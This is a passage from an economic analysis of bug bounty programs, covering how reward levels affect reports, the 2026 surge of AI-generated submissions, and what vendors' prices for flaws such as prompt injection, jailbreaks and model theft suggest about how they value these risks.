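Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professionals, who earn much of their income from bounties, from people who come across a flaw while using a product. The second group needs enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying more than that doesn't lead them to find more flaws. Most participants are in this group, which would explain why the overall number changes so little when rewards change.

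*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), a study of other companies' programs, also found a weak overall response. It used data from HackerOne, where Ng worked, and estimated a median elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, meaning that a 10 percent increase in rewards would bring only 1 to 2 percent more reports. The data included over 3,800 monthly observations of individual programs, according to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026). Sridhar and Ng concluded that security researchers are mostly motivated by things other than money. The Google results suggest that this is true for typical reports but not for the most valuable ones.

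Neither study shows what would happen if every vendor raised its rewards at once. Google increased its rewards while its main competitors mostly kept theirs the same, and some of the productive newcomers to its program may have come from other companies' programs. The effect may also fade. The number of high-merit reports and of flaws in the most important products seemed to taper off later in 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier ones.

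### What the studies can tell us about AI flaws

Both studies mostly cover conventional flaws, and the HackerOne data predate ChatGPT. Research on AI bounties has concentrated on other questions. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examines AI vendors' bounty and disclosure policies. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) surveys programs that reward people for finding bias in AI systems. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, describes current AI bounties as significantly limited. None of the three seems to estimate how the number of reports changes with the reward.

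The finding about professionals probably applies to AI products too, since many of them can choose whether to look for bugs in a browser or an AI assistant. If Google doubled its $20,000 reward for rogue actions, some skilled people would probably switch to looking for bugs in Gemini.

The value of the additional reports is harder to predict. Because a vendor can't fully fix a model's weakness to prompt injection, a higher reward could attract many reports without making the product much safer.

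Google's records show that the number of high-merit reports rose in the two comparison programs in 2025, and most of the additional reports concerned AI products that Google had added to the abuse program. The rise came before Google introduced its separate AI reward table, so new targets may attract good reports even without higher rewards. But AI tools for finding flaws were also spreading that year, and the study can't separate the two effects.

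Anthropic added prizes partway through its public jailbreak challenge of February 2025, and the first successes came after that. It is unclear whether the prizes helped, because participants had also had more time to practice by then.

### How AI tools changed the supply of reports

Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in 2024 partly to avoid the effects of AI. Those effects were clear by March 2026, when submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled in three weeks and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

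Small open-source projects had the most trouble. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 20 submissions in the first weeks of 2026, including seven within 16 hours. ITPro (2026) reported that none described a vulnerability, although some identified ordinary bugs. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the bounty that January to remove the incentive for poor reports.

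Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5 percent of the reports he received in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). A report may take a maintainer two to eight hours to handle, according to the same article. At 5 percent, a project would spend 40 to 160 hours reviewing reports for each real vulnerability, and the reward could easily cost less than the review time.

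Some of the additional reports are valid, but paying for them can add to a backlog of unrepaired flaws. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which funds rewards for open-source projects, because AI-assisted researchers were finding flaws faster than developers could repair them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

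Vendors also use AI to search their own code. One of Google's agents, PageBreak, has found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws in the company's web apps (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google gains little from an outside report of a flaw that such an agent would soon have found anyway.

### Chrome and Android

In spring 2026 Google cut the base reward for a memory-safety flaw in Chrome to $500, with multipliers for flaws that attackers can reach and exploit more easily. According to Paganini, it also ended bonuses it had introduced the year before, citing the number of AI-generated reports. The maximum reward for a full exploit chain didn't change.

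Google said that AI had made long, detailed write-ups effortless to produce and that its own tools could now explain flaws and suggest fixes. It therefore wanted short reports containing "only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts", meaning a working demonstration and the files needed to check it. Microsoft's new Complete rating, by contrast, depends partly on whether a report explains the root cause.

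The cut to Chrome's rewards may have been too large. By October 2026 the base reward for memory corruption was $2,000, four times the amount in the spring.

Google raised its top Android rewards by half when it cut Chrome's. The maximum for taking over a Pixel's security chip rose from $1 million to $1.5 million. Google said it was prioritizing flaws that seriously affect users and are still hard for AI tools to find. It also reduced some lower Android rewards.

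Google expected its total payments to rise in 2026 despite the cuts. This is possible if the number of valid reports grows faster than the average reward falls.

### GitHub's two prices

GitHub began by tightening its standards in May 2026. *GitHub will start paying some bug bounty hunters in swag* (2026) reported that some researchers would receive branded merchandise instead of cash. From July 27, GitHub also had separate reward scales for the public and for invited researchers, whom it calls VIPs. The table uses the amounts GitHub (2026) published.

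| Severity | Public program | VIP program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub cut its public bug bounty rewards by at least half at every severity level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Before the cut, a critical flaw earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more. GitHub said it wanted to reduce noise and build a program that serious researchers find rewarding.

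A researcher can qualify for the VIP program with one critical-severity finding, two high, four medium or seven low. For example, someone who reports two high-severity flaws to the public program earns $10,000 and can then earn $20,000 for the next one. Newcomers can submit up to four reports before establishing a record on HackerOne.

This arrangement fits the evidence from Google quite well, because GitHub pays more to professionals, who respond to the size of the reward, and less to everyone else. Its weakness is that even excellent newcomers have to start at the public rate, and some of the best researchers in Google's study were newcomers.

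### Apple's cap and Google's freeze

Apple limited the number of reports instead of changing its rewards. In June 2026 it introduced a cap and a 30-day cooling-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. In a statement quoted in iPhone in Canada's *Apple Caps Bug Reports After Surge in Fake AI Security Flaws* (2026), Apple attributed the change to "the growing volume of AI-generated security submissions across the industry". It said researchers could easily request a higher limit so that critical reports would still get through.

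At least one company had trouble with the cap. Bynario, an Italian startup, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 potential flaws in Apple's software. One of them could give an attacker full control of a Mac, but Bynario couldn't report it because Apple had blocked further submissions, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. Bynario's chief executive estimated that the flaw would sell for $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. The estimate is the company's own, but the case shows that limiting the number of reports risks blocking an important one.

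Google tried stricter standards for its open-source program before it stopped accepting most reports. In March 2026 it began requiring stronger proof for some flaws and stopped paying for certain minor ones. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) attributes the change to AI-generated reports, many of which contained invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw or described bugs with little effect on security.

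The stricter rules evidently weren't enough. On October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the reason as "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". The program had paid $100 to $31,337 per flaw. It still accepts reports about the software's supply chain, such as an attack on the system that builds the software. Google has promised an update in early 2027.

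Google suggested that researchers try its other bounties or its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to open-source projects. Paying for repairs makes sense when flaws are easy to find and engineers' time is scarce. But researchers who switch to the other bounties may flood those programs with reports instead, possibly including the AI program.

### Whether restrictions help the vendor

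In a mathematical model by Oyama and colleagues, researchers and criminals race to find the same severe flaws. Rules such as requiring a deposit or proof make reporting more burdensome, so fewer researchers take part. The vendor spends less on triage, but criminals, who aren't affected by the rules, face less competition and win the race more often.

In one calculation, stricter rules reduce the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. This leaves the vendor clearly worse off if triage is free, but as triage costs rise, the loss shrinks and eventually becomes a gain. The break-even triage cost is higher for vendors that would suffer more from a breach, so stricter rules are riskier for them.

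The model also helps explain why vendors cut rewards. At the values Oyama and colleagues used, a vendor that constantly adjusts its bounty never benefits from the stricter rules, because it can discourage reports by paying less. But Stenberg acknowledged, months before he closed curl's bounty, that lower rewards also make a program less attractive to some highly skilled professionals.

The model predicts worse results from restrictions than it would if they affected only spammers, because it assumes that the rules burden expert researchers and that the number of reports rises with these experts' effort. In practice, a rule that stopped a thousand invented reports and no real ones would help almost any vendor.

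### Why routine rewards fall and top rewards rise

A reward has to cover a researcher's time and the risk of finding nothing. If a routine flaw takes 20 hours to find and the researcher values an hour at $100, the reward has to be about $2,000. If an AI tool reduces the work to four hours and costs $100 to run, $500 is enough. A vendor that keeps paying $2,000 will attract many people with the same tool, and most of them will submit duplicates that earn nothing.

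Hard findings can become more expensive at the same time, because skilled researchers can now earn more from routine flaws. Suppose a researcher earns $10,000 a month from routine flaws, and a full exploit chain would take six months with a 50 percent chance of success. Attempting the chain would mean giving up $60,000, so the reward would have to be at least $120,000 to be worth the attempt.

If AI then triples the researcher's routine income to $30,000 a month but doesn't help with the chain, the chain has to pay $360,000. The vendor can raise the top reward to that amount, or it can cut routine rewards by two-thirds, which lowers the required amount to $120,000. Google cut routine rewards for Chrome and kept the top reward the same, and it combined the two methods for Android.

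One researcher claims to have earned more than $500,000 from Google in under three months with an AI-assisted pipeline. The claim is unconfirmed but possible, since another researcher earned $811,000 from Chrome flaws in 2025. Google paid 747 researchers that year, TechRadar reported, which works out to about $22,900 each. If an automated pipeline can earn over 20 times that in three months, its owner has little reason to work for half a year on a single exploit chain.

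While some vendors have cut their routine rewards, OpenAI raised its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws in November 2026, when reports were already easy to produce. Its average payment had been only about $591 in the spring, so it may have been paying too little to attract professionals.

The case for higher top rewards also depends on AI helping less with hard findings than with routine ones. Hacktron's researchers used Claude to get from an image-processing flaw in a forum to OpenAI's internal code in less than 72 hours. If AI cut the time to build the exploit chain in the example from six months to two, the researcher would again give up $60,000, even at the higher routine income, and a $120,000 reward would again be enough.

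## What the prices show about how vendors value each risk

Rewards can depend on how hard a flaw is to find as well as how much damage it could do, so a vendor's reward table may not rank risks by severity. Google cut its Chrome rewards in spring 2026, and SecurityWeek reported that some of the new amounts were a tenth of the old ones. Attackers could do as much damage with those flaws as before, but AI tools had made them much easier to find.

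### How far a reward can be from the harm

A vendor gains from buying a report if the reward is less than the cost of the harm the report prevents, and a researcher gains if the reward covers the cost of the search. Any amount between those two limits suits both sides, and the limits can be far apart.

Suppose criminals could use a flaw to cause $10 million in losses, and there is a 2 percent chance they will do so before the vendor finds it. The expected harm is 0.02 × $10,000,000 = $200,000. If reviewing the report and repairing the flaw costs the vendor $5,000, it gains from any reward below $195,000. A researcher whose work costs $10,000 and has a 50 percent chance of success needs a reward of at least $20,000 to break even on average. A vendor that knows this will offer about $20,000, so the price depends almost entirely on the researcher's costs rather than the harm.

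If the flaw is instead a prompt injection with the same expected harm, and the repair prevents only a fifth of that harm because attackers can find another wording, the vendor gains from any reward below 0.2 × $200,000 − $5,000 = $35,000. It might therefore still offer $20,000. An outsider would see the same price for both reports, although the prompt injection report prevents only a fifth as much harm.

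### Five explanations of a price

Vendors most often cite expected harm as the basis for their prices. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, bases rewards on the potential harm of a bug and the quality of the report, according to its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*. Google (2012) said it would probably pay more for cross-site scripting in Google Wallet, a payment service, than in Google Art Project, where less user data was at risk. If harm determines the price, rewards should rise with the number of victims and the sensitivity of their data. They should also rise when a flaw becomes easier to find, because criminals will find it more easily too.

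If rewards reflect the skill and time a researcher needs to find a flaw, they should fall for flaws that become easier to find. In TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards*, two Google engineers explained the July 2024 increase by saying it was "taking much longer to find bugs" as Google's systems became more secure. HotHardware reported that Google cited both harm and difficulty for its 2026 changes to Android and Chrome rewards.

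A vendor may also pay more for flaws it can easily verify and fix. Chromium offers little or nothing for a theoretical bug without a demonstration, and adds $500 to $2,000 if its engineers use the researcher's patch. In 2026 Google shifted its Android program toward components it maintains itself and away from the Linux kernel, except for kernel flaws that a researcher proves are exploitable on Android or Google's devices. If so, a problem that is hard to reproduce or repair would earn little even if it is very harmful.

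Rival buyers affect rewards most for phones and browsers. Bugcrowd attributed Google's high rewards for device flaws to rare skills that are "often tied up in the offensive market", where brokers and governments buy flaws to use them. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, an economic study of bounties, models a firm that offers a reward to hackers who might otherwise exploit a flaw for profit. This reasoning predicts that vendors pay most for the flaws that spies and criminals want.

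Vendors don't necessarily match those buyers' offers. Chromium acknowledges that brokers may pay more. It argues that a broker also buys the researcher's silence and may use the flaw against activists or dissidents, while Google offers public credit and the freedom to publish. If a broker offered $400,000 for an exploit chain and Google offered $250,000, Google would attract only researchers who valued these benefits at $150,000 or more.

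Finally, a price may reflect a budget or a wish for publicity. Google wrote that launching a separate AI program underscored "the importance of this space". A vendor that wants publicity would probably advertise large maximums that few people can earn and change its prices around launches and events. A fixed budget seems less important at Google, which paid more than $290,000 for over 250 valid abuse reports in 2024, 40 percent more than in 2023. It also expected its overall spending to rise in 2026 even as it cut Chrome's rewards.

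A fall in the effort needed to find flaws explains Google's cuts to Chrome rewards better than a fall in expected harm does. But expected harm could also explain the cuts, because an outside report prevents less harm if Google's own tools would soon have found the flaw.

### Rogue actions and data exfiltration at Google

In flagship products, Google pays a third more for reports of rogue actions than for reports of data exfiltration, but in standard products it pays the same for both.

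Expected harm can explain this pattern. An assistant in Gmail or Drive may be able to send messages or delete files in the user's name, while one in a standard product such as AI Studio probably controls less that matters to the victim. The difficulty of finding a flaw is a weaker explanation. Causing an action might be harder because some products ask for confirmation first, but that should raise the reward in the standard tier too. The two kinds of attack hardly differ in ease of verification, since a researcher can demonstrate a deleted file about as easily as a stolen one.

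If competition from rival buyers determined these prices, the ranking would be reversed. Spyware customers mostly want to read people's messages, so their demand should make data exfiltration the more expensive flaw.

Harm therefore fits best, but Google's web table of February 2025 complicates this explanation. There, Google puts flaws that let an attacker impersonate a user in the same class as flaws that expose the user's data, and pays the same amount for both. If Google generally considered acting as someone worse than reading their data, it would presumably have separated the two there as well. The extra $5,000 may reflect a worry specific to AI assistants, or it may be too small to mean much.

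### Moderate flaws in Microsoft's two Copilots

Expected harm is a poor explanation for the rewards Microsoft offered for Copilot flaws. It offered up to $5,000 for a moderate flaw in consumer Copilot and nothing for one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product with access to an organization's emails and files. There is no obvious reason why moderate flaws would be easier to find in Microsoft 365 Copilot, or harder to verify and fix.

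The program's purpose better explains the difference, because the Microsoft 365 Copilot table applied only during Zero Day Quest, a competition for high-impact flaws.

The other rows don't show a consistent preference for either product. For critical improper access control, low- and medium-quality reports earned more for the office product. For critical information disclosure, a high-quality report earned $8,000 for the office product and $12,000 for the consumer product. Whether Microsoft seems to have worried more about business customers or consumers therefore depends on which type of vulnerability is compared.

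A permanent price table for Microsoft 365 Copilot would be a fairer test, because if Microsoft still paid nothing for moderate flaws, the competition couldn't be the reason.

### Safety and security at OpenAI

OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for a safety issue and up to $30,000 for an ordinary critical security flaw. It pays up to $100,000 before bonuses for an exceptional security flaw, but the $30,000 limit is the fairer comparison with the safety maximum.

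A gap that large could reflect a difference in harm, because a sign-in flaw might expose far more customers than an attack on individual agents. It could also reflect how hard the problems are to repair, since OpenAI has long objected to paying for problems that have no discrete fix.

OpenAI's biology bounty offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, even though OpenAI can't fully repair a model's susceptibility to jailbreaks. If prizes depended mainly on whether a flaw could be repaired, this one should be small. Its size makes more sense if OpenAI is paying for protection against extreme harm, for the weeks of skilled work an attempt may take, or for both. OpenAI is evidently willing to pay well for some failures of model behavior, so the $7,500 doesn't show that it places a low value on safety in general.

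Budgets may also affect prices. OpenAI raised its security ranges in November 2026 without any apparent change to the safety maximum, although the danger from hijacked agents hadn't obviously shrunk. This could easily happen if two teams have separate budgets.

Bounties also don't show everything OpenAI spends on security. In the sprint it announced that month, researchers from the security firm Cathedral were to work with OpenAI's staff to test its defenses using OpenAI's own models. A company that buys this kind of testing may need fewer reports from the public, even if it is very worried about an intrusion.

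### Jailbreaks at Google and Anthropic

Google pays nothing for a jailbreak, while Anthropic reportedly pays up to $35,000. Harm alone would explain this gap only if a jailbroken Gemini were far less dangerous than a jailbroken Claude, and nothing in either company's bounty rules suggests that it is.

Google's explanation, as given by Kotsovinos and Flynn, is that the feedback function in each product records details its safety teams need, such as the model version and the user's context. The teams use these details to work out what went wrong and then retrain the model as a whole. Anthropic handles ordinary jailbreaks in a similar way, accepting reports by email and publishing no reward for them.

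The main disagreement is over universal jailbreaks. Anthropic made them easier to verify by using a fixed list of questions and an automated grader. It also tended to offer money when it had new safeguards to test, so it was paying for the tests as much as for the jailbreaks. Google might get similar tests from its employees or contractors, which its reward table wouldn't show.

Two of Anthropic's payments suggest that it doesn't set rewards by potential harm alone. In 2026 it paid $4,800 to RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, for reporting a flaw in the software that runs Claude Code in GitHub projects. An attacker could have used the flaw to plant hostile code in a component that thousands of other projects download. A year earlier, Anthropic had paid $20,000 for a universal jailbreak of a demonstration system, although the jailbreak put no customers at risk.

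The jailbreak probably took more work, and Anthropic had promised a fixed prize for it. It also revealed a weakness in a type of safeguard that Anthropic planned to rely on for more dangerous models. The $20,000 may therefore reflect future harm that the company expected, which an outsider can't infer from the table.

### Apple's servers and Apple's models

Apple offers $50,000 to $1 million for breaking the protections of Private Cloud Compute. It lists no reward for making a model misbehave, but it may still pay for issues it hasn't listed.

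The difference in potential harm explains part of the contrast, since an intruder on a server might read requests from many people. Ease of verification probably also matters. Apple has made specific promises about what its servers do, so it can check whether an attack broke one. It has made no comparable promise that a model will never follow a hidden instruction.

Publicity is a plausible motive too. Apple wants customers to believe its privacy claims because outsiders can test them, and a $1 million offer supports that message even if nobody ever collects it. But Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000, the full published amount for his type of attack, so the published prices aren't only publicity.

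In October 2025 Apple doubled its top iPhone reward to $2 million but left the rewards for its Private Cloud Compute servers unchanged. Competition from other buyers may explain the difference. Spyware firms have bought iPhone exploits for years, but there is no public sign of a similar market for attacks on Private Cloud Compute.

### Why model theft earns so little

Google's reward for model theft is the hardest price to explain. When Google first published rules for AI flaws in 2023, it said it placed "a high priority on protecting these assets", meaning details such as a model's architecture and weights (its parameters). Yet its AI program reportedly pays at most $5,000 for reporting a way to steal them, which is a quarter of the reward for a rogue action in a flagship product and the same as the reward for phishing enablement.

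The $5,000 may apply only to theft through the model itself, for example by computing the parameters from its answers. An attacker could also break into the computer that stores them. That requires no interaction with a model, so by Google's definition the flaw would be conventional and a different reward table would apply. Google doesn't say how it would classify stolen parameters, so the table below uses the most likely categories. The web amounts range from those for Google's ordinary applications to those for its most sensitive ones.

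| How the attacker gets the parameters | Likely category | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Computes them from the model's answers | Model theft, AI program | Up to $5,000 (October 2025) |
| Uses a missing access check on the file | Exposure of "other" data, web program | $5,000 to $13,337 (February 2025) |
| Gains unrestricted access to files or a database | Server access, web program | $50,000 to $75,000 (February 2025) |
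| Runs code on the server | Server access, web program | $75,000 to $101,010 (February 2025) |

The same loss could therefore earn a researcher 20 times as much if it resulted from running code on one of Google's more sensitive servers. An attack that ran code in Borg, Google's internal infrastructure, might be considered for the $250,000 tier.

A researcher who broke into such a server would probably report access to the server rather than model theft, because Google asks people to submit a flaw as soon as they discover it, without looking around. The panel then considers the maximum impact, and the parameters would be one of several things an attacker could have taken.

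The amounts for a missing access check are harder to explain. Google reserves its higher rewards for flaws that expose personal or other confidential user information. A model's parameters are neither, so they probably count as "other" data. A missing check that exposed them in an ordinary application would then earn $5,000, the same as the AI program's maximum for model theft. The same rules set a standard reward of $500 for incidents such as an employee accidentally publishing a confidential document.

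These amounts suggest that Google mainly pays for reports of flaws that could harm users. Its web rules define a qualifying flaw as one that substantially affects the confidentiality or integrity of user data. Its 2023 AI rules applied a similar test to some attacks on models. For example, a hidden backdoor qualified only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data. Model theft was in scope without any such condition, but Google would bear most of the loss. Google could still guard its own secrets closely while designing its bounty to protect customers.

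### Whether anyone could steal a model this way

Google may also expect very few reports. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. If each answer contains 2 kilobytes of text and the attacker learns nothing beyond that text, copying the whole model takes at least a billion answers, which would cost $10 million at one cent each. That is far more than the $5,000 reward, and Google would probably notice the traffic.

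The 2023 rules also covered theft of a model's exact architecture, which is far less information than the complete model and might be much cheaper to obtain. If the rules still cover it, the $5,000 may be meant for reports about a model's design, with complete theft of a large model as a theoretical possibility.

But rarity alone doesn't explain a low price, because a vendor could offer $1 million for an attack it considered impossible and get some good publicity at no cost. Google's modest offer suggests that neither publicity nor the need to outbid other buyers is the main influence on prices in this row. Competitors and foreign governments would presumably pay far more than $5,000 for a leading model.

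Another reason could be that the problem is hard to fix. A developer can limit how many questions each customer asks and watch for suspicious patterns, but it can't stop answering questions. As with the social network's contact lookup, a quota only slows the attacker down. Google might therefore be able to do little in response to a report.

Other developers' prices are similar. Microsoft offered up to $8,000 for model theft in consumer Copilot, and OpenAI's safety program, which pays at most $7,500, covers flaws that expose the company's proprietary information. The categories differ, and OpenAI doesn't mention parameters. Still, three companies that depend on secret models have set low limits, which makes it less likely that Google's was an oversight.

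Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between these explanations:

- A published payment for an intrusion that exposed model parameters would show which table Google uses. An award of $75,000 or more would mean that the $5,000 says little about the value of the model.
- The number of model theft reports since 2023 would show whether the category is rarely used. Google hasn't published it.
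- A cheaper method of extracting parameters would separate harm from search cost. Google should raise the reward if it is pricing harm, and has less reason to do so if it is pricing researchers' work.

The difference between the two tables is the best-supported explanation for now, because it follows from Google's own rules. The expected lack of reports is compatible with this explanation. The claim that Google cares little about losing its models has the weakest support, although a company's statement that something is a high priority is not strong evidence that it is.

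### What a reward table can and can't show

A price table can show how a vendor ranks reports within one program. Google would rather receive one more report of a rogue action in Gemini than one more report of model theft through Gemini, assuming both qualify and are equally well written. But it may rank the underlying risks differently. A company that already has a hundred engineers protecting its models may gain little from an outsider's report of model theft, even if theft is what its executives fear most.

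The ranking is most reliable when it compares vulnerabilities that differ in only one condition. Microsoft's severity rules lower a prompt injection from critical to important if the victim has to click, which halves the maximum reward. The technique and the stolen data can be identical in both cases, so Microsoft must consider the need for a click important. Comparing that injection with a deserialization flaw is much less informative because they differ in reach, difficulty and ease of repair.

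A table of rewards can't show the harm from a vulnerability in dollars. At best, a payment sets a lower limit on what the report was worth to the vendor. Apple presumably considered Selmanaj's report worth at least $150,000, including any benefit to Apple's reputation, but it might have been willing to pay ten times that. Some of Google's amounts aren't meant to look like estimates of damage. The $31,337 and $13,337 rewards play on hackers' spellings of "elite", and the digits of $101,010 are 42 in binary.

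Comparisons between firms are even weaker evidence of how vendors value each risk. Google pays $15,000 for data exfiltration by prompt injection in its main products, and Microsoft offered at most $8,000 in Copilot. This doesn't show that Google values its users' privacy almost twice as much, because Microsoft's own prices for the same type of flaw differ by more. Microsoft offers up to $30,000 for inference manipulation in Dynamics 365, nearly four times its Copilot maximum.
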